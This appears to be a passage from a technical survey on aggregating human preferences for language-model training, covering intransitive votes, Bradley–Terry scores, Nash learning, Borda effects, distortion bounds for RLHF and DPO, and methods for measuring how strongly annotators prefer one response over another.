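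Much of the inconsistency comes from the order in which a judge sees the two responses. Xu and colleagues found that the order affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices on more than 96% of instructions. Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations, but some remained even where the order made no difference. Cycles were most common when the models were similar in quality. When the results were combined across all instructions, the 20 models formed no cycle.

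Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise could explain all the inconsistency in models' choices. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, repeating each question with different wordings and with the options in both orders. They then checked for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C at least as often as either. Nearly every model violated this condition on every task, by more than a single ranking with independent noise would allow. A model can violate the condition without its preferences forming a cycle, but some of the violations were cycles. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

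A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted new choices better than a single ordering. A single model can then produce a cycle as the three annotators did, by answering from different orderings on different occasions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to switch between an ordering of 50 US cities by population that put Denver third and one that put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues note that correlated errors could also produce similar patterns.

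### Why fit a score anyway?

A score can still be a good summary if the cycles are local. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, any set of responses divides in exactly one way into groups ranked from best to worst. Each group is either a single response or a cycle, and every response in a higher group beats every response in a lower one. A score can therefore get every comparison between groups right. If the only cycle is among three poor responses, it doesn't matter to someone who wants a good one. A cycle among the best responses matters more, but if its majorities are all 51%, any response the developer picks from it will lose only narrowly.

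*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) takes this approach to reward-model data. It treats the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to partly cyclic preferences, and corrects or gives less weight to labels that create local cycles. Gupta and Kumar tried a similar repair, reversing the fewest choices needed to remove all cycles. This didn't consistently bring the judges' rankings closer to human ones, because there were so few cycles to remove.

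AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an AI judge, compared every model with one fixed baseline, and changing the baseline changed the ranking. Xu and colleagues found that comparing all the models with one another and fitting Bradley–Terry scores was a good remedy. It raised the correlation with Arena's ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%.

These results support using a score to rank models and to represent data with few cycles. They are less informative about subjective prompts on which large groups want different things, where a score would hide the disagreement.

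### Nash learning

Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the score with a neural network that takes a prompt and two responses together and estimates the probability that people prefer the first response. Because the network compares pairs, it can learn that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Training is then a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response people prefer. Liu and colleagues write the objective as

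max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

where P is the average win rate when each policy draws its own response. The aim is a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent. No policy can guarantee more than 50%, since the opponent could be an exact copy. In practice, KL penalties keep both policies close to the starting model.

Suppose the policy answers the vaccine question with A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. With two-to-one majorities, its win rates are

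Against A: 1/2 + (c − b)/6

Against B: 1/2 + (a − c)/6

Against C: 1/2 + (b − a)/6

A policy guarantees a 50% win rate only if none of the three brackets is negative. This requires c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a, so all three must be equal. The equilibrium policy therefore gives each response one third of the time. A policy that always gave A would win only a third of its comparisons with a policy that always gave C.

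If the majorities are unequal, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B with 90% of the vote, B beats C with 60% and C beats A with 60%. In equilibrium, a player chooses C two thirds of the time, and A and B one sixth each. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit would rank A first, because A wins 65% of its comparisons and C only 50%. A's large margin over B raises its score in the fit, but in the game that margin helps A only when the opponent plays B.

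The same equilibrium is an older voting rule called maximal lotteries, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) traces to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. A maximal lottery is a random choice among the options that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other option or lottery. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that Nash learning without a limit on KL divergence is this rule.

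### What changes without a score

If one response beats every other, Nash learning always gives that response, even when the others form a cycle. Reward-based training can favor a different one. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two annotators rank the responses A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, but A wins 70% of its comparisons and C only 60%. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks A first, even though these preferences contain no cycle. Gölz and colleagues prove a better worst-case guarantee for Nash learning than for RLHF when people's utilities differ.

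When no response beats all the others, Nash learning chooses at random among at least three. This can preserve minority tastes in, for example, how to explain vaccines, but two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. A developer may find that hard to defend if the answers are different medical recommendations.

Selection also takes more work. A reward model can choose among 16 responses with 16 scores, while comparing every pair takes 120 judgments. Progress is harder to measure too, because a policy always wins half its comparisons against itself. If a developer only trains each new version to beat the last one, the versions could go from A to C to B and back to A, even though each would win two thirds of the votes against its predecessor.

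In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a related game in which a judge scores each pair on several criteria and the policy has to do well on the criterion where it does worst. The judge's preferences formed fewer cycles when it judged the criteria separately, but some cycles remained. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model and compared it with one trained on a weighted sum of the criteria.

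| Training method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 37.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| Worst criterion, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 51.2 |
| Worst criterion, adapting opponent | 49.2 | 55.4 |

The full game did best, but using a fixed opponent already produced most of the gain, so handling cycles between policies can explain only part of it. AI judges scored both benchmarks, so people might not see the same improvement.

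Nash learning still uses only win rates, so it doesn't measure how much better one response is than another. It gives all the probability to a response that beats every alternative with 51% of the vote, whether the other 49% of voters would barely notice the difference or be seriously harmed.

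## What does a single score mean when people disagree?

Suppose an assistant can present train times as a wide table (A) or a short list (B). For the 60% of users with large screens, A has a utility of 1 and B has a utility of 0.9. For the 40% on phones, who can't read the table, A has a utility of 0 and B has a utility of 1. B has the higher average utility, at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94, compared with 0.60 for A.

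Suppose each user votes according to their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing A over B with probability σ(β(u_A − u_B)). The result depends on β, which measures how reliably users choose what they prefer.

| β | Large-screen users who pick A | Phone users who pick A | All users who pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% |
| 16 | 83% | 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 60% |

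With two options, the one with more votes gets the higher score. So B scores higher when choices are noisy (β = 5) and A scores higher when they are nearly deterministic (β = 50), although nobody's utilities have changed.

At β = 1 the logistic curve is almost straight. The large-screen users' weak preference moves their vote 2 points from an even split, and the phone users' preference, which is ten times as strong, moves theirs 23 points. At β = 5 the phone users already choose B almost every time, so raising β further adds little to their vote. The large-screen users' vote keeps shifting toward A, and by β = 50 they choose A almost every time too. Each person then counts about equally, however much they care, so the larger group wins.

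The averages are valid only if a utility of 1 means the same for everyone. As with the drug question and the poem, we can't confirm this from votes, because people with a weaker preference produce the same votes if they choose more reliably.

### Scores follow the Borda count

A reward model that scores answers about train times takes the prompt and the response as input, but not the size of the voter's screen. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, which also includes who the annotator is, their mood and how they understood the instructions. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry model fit to votes with hidden context ranks options by Borda score, which is an option's average chance of being preferred to the other options. The proof assumes unlimited votes, spread equally over all pairs, and a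 separate score for each option.

The result follows because the best scores make each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Suppose A won more often than B but had the same score or a lower one. The model would then predict that A does no better than B against any third option and wins at most half of its comparisons with B. A's predicted wins would be no higher than B's, which contradicts the votes.

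Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options and people who never make mistakes:

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average utility** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Borda score** | 60% | 65% | 25% |

A has by far the highest average utility and beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. The fit still ranks B first, because B beats C with 90% of the vote. In every pair, the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility, so the wrong order doesn't come from a majority outvoting a minority with stronger preferences.

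An option's Borda score is also its percentile when each person ranks all the options by utility, averaged over people. A person's top option gets the same percentile whether they desperately need it or only slightly prefer it to the rest. In a hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an assistant advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little but harms the poorer students a lot.

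Ignoring extreme utilities can also be an advantage, since giving them full weight would let a small group with very strong preferences decide the outcome. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) links Borda's tendency to favor broadly acceptable options to models that feel like "the safe average".

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda scores give the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each option (with a mild condition on its shape). The train example doesn't meet the same-distribution condition, because opinions of the table vary far more than opinions of the list.

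Borda also gives annotators a reason to lie. Someone who likes B best, A second and C least can help B by voting for C over A, which lowers A's score.

A better way of fitting scores would not solve the problem in general. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In a second population, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. If people never make mistakes, both populations split evenly between A and B. Any method that uses only these votes must rank A and B the same way in both populations, so it gets the order of the averages wrong in at least one.

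### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should learn a distribution of scores for each response, so that developers can see where people disagree. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a spread d, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(d_A² + d_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. This is Thurstone's full law without the correlation term, with a network supplying the spreads. In a second version, the network assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement and not a shortage of data, so it needn't shrink as votes accumulate.

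They first tried this on artificial options with known average utilities between 0 and 1. Each option with an average of 0.8 or more was worth twice its average to half the population and nothing to the other half. Ordinary scores followed the Borda count, which ranks these options near the middle even though they have the highest averages. The new method correctly gave these options wide distributions.

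The main experiment used a public Anthropic data set in which annotators judged some pairs of responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The prompts tended to reveal which criterion applied, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion. They trained reward models from Llama 2 7B and tested them on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the reward models scored one safe response and one harmful one.

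| Reward model | Votes used in training | Scores the harmful response higher | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten scores, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, using the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

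A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt does well on one criterion and badly on the other, so its distribution is wide and its 1st percentile is low. Judging responses by that percentile led to roughly half as many failures as using the single score trained on both kinds of vote. The failure rate of the version with a mean and spread also fell, from 30.5% to 20.3%. When its training data mixed the two criteria, its distributions were much wider relative to the differences between responses, so the conflict was detectable without criterion labels.

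The improvement came entirely from the cautious rule, since the mean of the learned distribution did worse than an ordinary score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them. The cautious rule suits jailbreaks but could work badly for other disagreements. If 2% of people detest a response, its 1st percentile is low however much everyone else likes it. The method also learns from the same comparisons as before, so it can't identify average utility when those comparisons are insufficient to determine it.

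### How much average utility can the votes cost?

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss. They assume that each user gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and votes by their own Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for everyone. For any population, they divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility a method achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations, with unlimited users. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. Choosing the table of train times at β = 50 gives a ratio of 0.94/0.60, or 1.57, so a method that makes this choice has a distortion of at least 1.57.

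If each user casts one vote, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. For large β, D is close to β/2.

A population like the one in their proof shows why. Let β be 4.6, and suppose 18.7% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Against any other response, the special response gets 99% of the first group's votes and 39% of the second group's, or 50% overall. The other responses also tie with one another, so a method can find the special response only by luck. Yet the special response has an average utility of 0.187, which is 2.3 times the 0.081 of each other response. This ratio approaches D as the second group's utility of 0.1 shrinks towards zero.

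D is the ratio of how far a slight preference moves a person's vote, per unit of utility, to how far the strongest possible preference does. A slight preference moves the vote by β/4 per unit of utility, which is the slope of the logistic curve at its steepest. The strongest possible preference, a utility difference of 1, moves it by σ(β) − 1/2. At β = 4.6 these are 1.15 and 0.49, so D is 2.34.

Gölz and colleagues use β = 4.6 as their example because a person with this β picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 1% of the time. A method with a distortion of 2.34 always achieves at least 43% (1/2.34) of the best possible average utility, which they consider a reasonable guarantee.

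The guarantee describes the worst population, and most populations should do better. In the train example at β = 5, voting selects the better option with no loss. The guarantee weakens as people become more reliable, and at β = 50 it allows a ratio of 25.

### Standard training and Nash learning

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, has a distortion of exactly D. The proof bounds how often a response x beats a response y:

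P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) × U(x) − (σ(β) − 1/2) × U(y)

where U is average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Put the Nash policy in place of x and the best policy in place of y, and the left side is at least zero. The best policy's average utility is then at most D times the Nash policy's.

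Without a limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF puts all its probability on the option with the highest Borda score, and in this analysis DPO does the same. Gölz and colleagues prove that the resulting distortion is at most D² and, for large β, at least about β, which is twice the distortion of Nash learning. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lower the upper bound to 2D for voters who rank every option with Bradley–Terry noise. At β = 4.6, this reduces the bound from 5.5 to 4.7, and the improvement grows with β.

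| Method | Distortion without a KL limit, for large β | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one vote per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | About β | Can grow exponentially with β |

With a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy inside the limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF can do far worse. Suppose β is 10 and there are three responses:

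| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,999 in 5,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly all the comparisons are against C. Both A and B almost always lose to it, but B wins slightly more often because a few people love it, about 2.5 times in 10,000 compared with 2.2 for A. So B gets a higher score than A. But the starting policy hardly ever writes C, and the KL limit stops training from making C common. Training can therefore only shift probability between A and B, and nearly all of it goes to B. The policy's average utility is then about 0.0002, when it could have been about 0.1.

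This failure occurs only when the data is dominated by a response that the policy almost never gives. Developers often collect comparisons of the policy's own responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the distribution of compared responses matches the policy's. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". They study a version that clips rewards to keep them within fixed limits, and their analysis focuses on the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model's outputs.

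RLHF's distortion can be unlimited if developers draw the two responses in a pair in a correlated way, making some pairs much more common than the responses' own frequencies would imply. Gölz and colleagues worry that this could affect Arena, but Arena now weights votes in a way that should remove much of the danger.

### Several votes from the same person

The lower bound for all methods applies when each user votes once, because a single vote can't show whether that user's preference is weak or strong. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* asks how often the same person would have to repeat the same comparison on the same task. If an option wins W of d repeated votes, one of its estimators takes the option's lead in utility to be

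(H_W − H_(d−W)) / β

where H_k is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and H_0 is zero. Averaging these estimates over many people gives the average difference in utility, with an error that shrinks exponentially as d grows. For a fixed β, the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. No method can do fundamentally better.

The number of repeats this estimator needs depends heavily on β, though. In the train example at β = 20, A wins 53% of single votes, and nine repeats per person are enough to put B ahead. At β = 50, it takes about a thousand repeats per person, because phone users almost never make the mistakes that would show how strongly they prefer the list.

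The calculation also assumes that a person's repeated votes are independent, but people remember what they chose. Most people also vote only a few times. Arena's data from January 2024 contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, usually on different prompts.

### Axioms for combining preferences

Another way to judge a method is to list conditions that any fair result should meet, which avoids comparing one person's utility with another's. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward learning against two such conditions:

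- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the final ranking must put it higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent it, the final ranking must be that one.

They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, as in the last layer of a typical reward model, and that each person ranks responses using their own weights. They prove that the Bradley–Terry loss and many similar losses violate both conditions, even when the data include everyone's complete ranking.

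A simplified version of their construction has four options with two features each. Sixty percent of people give the features weights of 1 and 3, and the other 40% give them weights of −1 and 0.

| Option | Features | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.50 |
| B | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.32 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

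Everybody prefers D to C, but the fit puts C higher. Most of the comparisons involve A or B, and the weights that fit them best are about 0.19 and 0.13. With those weights, D loses more on the first feature than it gains on the second. The unanimous vote for D over C has little influence because C and D are nearly identical, so changing the weights would barely change the predicted result. The fitted ranking also violates the second condition, since the first group's weights produce the majority's ranking of A, B, D, C.

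The mistake has almost no effect here, since C and D are so similar, and the theorem doesn't establish how often larger mistakes occur. The first violation also depends on the limited form of the reward. If every option could have its own score, the fit would score D above C, because D would have the higher Borda score. Majority consistency would still fail in some cases, as in the three-option example where B had the highest Borda score.

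Fitting the reward to the majority's choice on each pair satisfies the second condition. But Ge and colleagues prove that with weighted-sum rewards, any rule that uses only majority choices violates Pareto optimality in some cases. Their alternative uses Copeland scores. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options it beats by a majority. The rule considers only the options that some set of weights can place first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and it gives first place to the one with the highest score. It then fills second place the same way, with first place fixed, and so on down the list. This rule satisfies both conditions and two more: an option that most people rank first comes first, and a winner can't lose by moving up in someone's ranking.

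The rule needs the majority's choice on every pair and a list of unanimous preferences, which developers could only estimate from samples. It ignores strength of preference, so in the train example at β = 50 it would choose the table. It also outputs only an order, while training with a KL penalty depends on the gaps between scores. Ge and colleagues present their work as theory and don't claim the rule trains better models.

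### Leaderboards for groups with different needs

Someone who consults a leaderboard may try its top few models and keep the one they like best. That person needs one good model near the top, which is different from needing a high average. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe two populations choosing among six models, A to F. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from A to F and 40% rank them from F to A. The second has ten equal groups:

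| Group | Ranking | Group | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C F D E | 6 | A D E F C B |
| 2 | C B D F E A | 7 | A D E F B C |
| 3 | C D A F B E | 8 | B C E F A D |
| 4 | A E B F D C | 9 | B C E F D A |
| 5 | B E D F A C | 10 | A C D F E B |

In both populations, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins every pairwise comparison by 60% to 40%, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models from A to F both times. In the second population, everyone's favourite is in the top three. In the first, the top three are the models that 40% of people like least, and putting F third would give those people a model they prefer with little harm to the others. Collecting more votes won't help distinguish the two populations unless someone records which votes came from the same person.

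Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called local stability. A set of k models is locally stable if, for each model outside the set, no more than 1/k of people prefer that model to every model in the set. A ranking is stable if its top model, top two, top three and so on are each locally stable. In the first population, the top three are unstable because 40% of people prefer F to all of them and the limit is a third. The order A, B, F meets the condition.

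Their algorithm adds models in rounds, each time looking for ones that suit people whom the earlier choices served badly. To choose k models, it asks each person a number of questions roughly proportional to k. It guarantees that at most about a 16/k share of people prefer any one excluded model to the whole set. For a top five, that limit is above 100% and so rules nothing out, which leaves simulations as the evidence for short lists.

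The main simulation used the 20 leading models from a set of 140,000 Arena votes, with a Bradley–Terry ranking of them for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Its artificial users had rankings that varied randomly around the category rankings. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking was unstable for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation it was unstable only for the top five, and with high variation it was stable. Two versions of the new method were stable in every case, although in sample runs some users had to answer 45 and 95 questions.

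The published category rankings suggest where the instability came from. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in two categories that together made up 30% of users, but sixth overall. That share is above the limits for a top four (a quarter) and a top five (a fifth), but below the limit for a top three (a third). In a sample run, one version of the new method restored stability by ranking the preview second, directly below the finished version. The finished version was already first overall, so these users could choose a close relative of their favourite. Local stability depends on how many people would prefer an excluded model, not how much they would gain from it.

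## Can people report how strongly they prefer one response?

Votes don't show how much an improvement matters, so a developer who wants to weigh one improvement against another needs other information. The most direct way to get it is to ask annotators how much better the winning response is. Developers can also try to infer strength from how fast people choose or how many of them agree. The resulting numbers are useful for trade-offs only if the same number represents the same strength of preference across prompts and people.

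| Method | What would make the strengths comparable | What can break this |
|---|---|---|
| Graded answers, such as "slightly better" | Everyone uses each grade for the same size of improvement on every prompt | Some people are generous with "much better", or are generous only on some topics |
| Separate ratings of each response | Every step on the scale is worth the same on every prompt | The scale has a top and a bottom, which squeezes large differences |
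| Willingness to pay | A dollar is worth the same to everyone | People differ in wealth, and the payments may be imaginary |
| Choices between lotteries | People follow expected utility, and the lotteries cover several prompts | People treat certainty and small probabilities inconsistently, and each person still has their own unit |
| Response times | Everyone is equally cautious, and reading time is known | Long texts and careful annotators make strong preferences look weak |
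| Agreement among annotators | People disagree only when an improvement is small | Trivial differences can be obvious, and important ones hard to see |

### Graded answers

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked three to five annotators to grade each pair of responses. The grades were "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction, with no option for a tie. Agreement among the raw grades was only 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then removed outlying grades, along with the 10% of pairs whose remaining grades were still far apart and the 22% whose average grade rounded to zero. This raised agreement to 0.878. But some of the discarded pairs may have been close in quality, which is useful information when measuring strength of preference.

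To train on grades, developers have to turn them into numbers. Wang and colleagues set the three grades to m = 1, 2 and 3 and tried two changes to the Bradley–Terry loss. With Δ for the preferred response's lead in score, these are

Margin: −ln σ(Δ − m)

Scaled: −m ln σ(Δ)

The margin loss trains the reward model to score the preferred response further above the other when the grade is stronger. The scaled loss instead gives the pair more weight, as if a "much better" vote had been cast three times. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both reached 91.5% accuracy, while the model trained with the scaled loss reached 92.7%. So the grades contained useful information, but no annotator had said that "much better" was worth three times as much as "slightly better".

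Grades can also be defined numerically. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. Training then aims for a predicted share of 75%, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 3, or 1.10. The method assumes that grades average out to the true share. For example, if 80% of people prefer a response and annotators can answer only "better", "same" or "worse", the assumption could be met by 60% answering "better" and 40% "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

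Liu and colleagues found in experiments that finer grades produced more accurate reward models. They define a grade by how many people would agree with the preference, which makes grades comparable across prompts but doesn't measure how much an improvement matters. Some developers collect grades but hardly use them. The Llama 3 team, for example, recorded four levels of strength, merged the top two for training and discarded the others.

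Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the thresholds between grades from the data. In their model, an annotator perceives the gap between two responses' scores plus a logistic error, and the grade depends on which thresholds this perceived gap passes. Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A response that scores 2 higher than the other is then graded "much better" 27% of the time, "better" 35% and "slightly better" 20%. In the remaining 18% of cases, the annotator sees no difference or prefers the other response.

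On 448 test pairs, this model predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Older methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at most 16% and 49%. The new model's advantage in choosing the better response was less clear. It had the best average accuracy in 7 of 12 combinations of benchmark, training data and base model, while one of the older methods was best in 4.

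This model uses the same thresholds for all annotators. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one grade, accuracy barely changed because the thresholds could adjust. But one set of thresholds can't fit both a generous annotator and a strict one, or annotators who are generous about poems and strict about medicine.

### Separate ratings

Wang and colleagues' annotators also rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The difference between two ratings correlated with the grade at 0.90, but the ratings were coarser, since annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings. A reward model trained on the ratings alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, about the same as one trained on the grades. Training first on the ratings and then on the grades with the scaled loss gave 93.7%.

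Rating every response on the same 1-to-5 scale doesn't make ratings comparable across prompts. Replacing dangerous medical advice with an excellent answer raises the rating by at most four points, and so does replacing an awful poem with an excellent one. Whitfill and Slocum also object that a response rated 5 isn't meaningfully five times as good as one rated 1.

Ratings provide a standard of quality, which comparisons lack. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that learns to place responses labelled good, normal or bad in matching parts of its scale. A developer could use the model to reject a bad response even when every alternative is worse. But the labels made little difference to how accurately the model ranked responses. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, and accuracy on RewardBench fell for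 all four model sizes.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a method from economics. Their annotators picked the better response and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. An annotator who would pay $5 for one improvement and $1 for another has valued both in money, even if one concerns a drug and the other a poem.

The reward model then learns to predict these amounts. If w is the amount someone would pay to move from response y to response y′ on prompt x, training minimises

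Σ (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

If three annotators would pay 1, 2 and 9 for the same improvement, the best estimate of the gap between the two responses is the average, 4. Unlike giving each person one vote, averaging lets one strong preference outweigh several weak ones, but it also lets a mistyped amount do so.

Maximising the average learned reward should then select the best model. Whitfill and Slocum prove that it does, given amounts that are accurate and cover every pair of responses. Their impossibility theorem doesn't apply here because the amounts contain more than an ordering. They also adapt DPO to learn from the amounts without a separate reward model. The new method, CDPO (cardinal DPO), minimises

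Σ ( β ln(π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)) − β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) − w )²

Ordinary DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two responses. CDPO targets a gap of w, so an improvement with a small w changes the policy only slightly.

Whitfill and Slocum released CardinalPrefs, a data set in which five annotators priced the improvement from one response to the other in more than 25,000 pairs. The pairs came from Arena conversations and an Anthropic data set. The annotators estimated that giving an amount as well as a preference made each judgment take 6–10% longer. In a pair with a high value of 6.34, one response listed common data structures and the other was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair valued at 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

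Whitfill and Slocum trained one model with CDPO and one with DPO, then used each model's implied score gaps to predict the amounts for new pairs. CDPO's mean squared error was 55.92% lower. They take this as evidence that the amounts contain information that Bradley–Terry training misses. The comparison favours CDPO, though, because it was trained to minimise this kind of error and DPO wasn't. Training on squared error also pulls predictions towards the average, which would reduce CDPO's error even if the amounts were very noisy.

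### Three tests of the method

The first experiment used the pairs of models mentioned earlier, which differed on only three prompts. Training could change only the probability θ of behaving like the first model instead of the second.

If each model gives one fixed response to each of the three prompts, CDPO starting from θ = 1/2 minimises Σ (βL − wᵢ)², where L = ln(θ/(1 − θ)) and wᵢ is the amount in favour of the first model on prompt i (negative if the second model's response is better). This makes βL equal to the average of the three amounts, so CDPO favours the model with the larger total value. DPO favours the model that wins at least two of the three prompts.

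CDPO chose the model the annotator preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the annotator was indifferent. It follows that annotators were indifferent in 12 of the 48 cases, preferred CDPO's choice in 32, and preferred DPO's in 4.

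This is the most direct evidence that stated amounts help predict preferences between models. But annotators who had already priced the three improvements might have chosen between models by adding up their own figures. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions of the experiment and expanded one whose early results looked promising, which could have exaggerated the difference.

In the second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum simulated annotators by using an existing reward model to score pairs of responses from a large data set, and they treated its scores as the truth. CDPO learned from the exact difference in score, while DPO learned only which response scored higher. When they trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model with each method, CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward. It did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was greatest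 on pairs with large differences in score. Real annotators can't report differences this precisely, so the experiment shows how much knowing the strength of preferences could help if people could report it without error.

The third experiment repeated the training with the amounts people reported in CardinalPrefs. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model ranked the annotators' preferred response higher, according to the reward implied by its probabilities. The AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the importance weights and judged whether each improvement was in substance or style.

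| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better than DPO on pairs that people or Claude considered important and worse on style. Whitfill and Slocum had predicted this, because the method is meant to give up less valuable improvements for more valuable ones. CDPO also won about 55% more Arena-Hard comparisons than DPO, though both models lost more than 90% of theirs. The two scored nearly the same on factual and exam benchmarks.

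At the table's setting of β = 0.1, neither model did much better than a coin toss over all pairs. The results depended heavily on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. With β = 0.25, both ranked only 34% correctly. CDPO led on the weighted measures at all three settings, but its lead on pairs weighted by willingness to pay varied from 4 to 28 points. The results are therefore stronger evidence that strength information helps than of how much it helps.

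### What a stated dollar measures

Nobody in these experiments paid for a better response. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that hypothetical and real payments usually don't differ greatly, but that research concerned other goods. It may not apply to an annotator who has to imagine buying an answer to a stranger's medical question.

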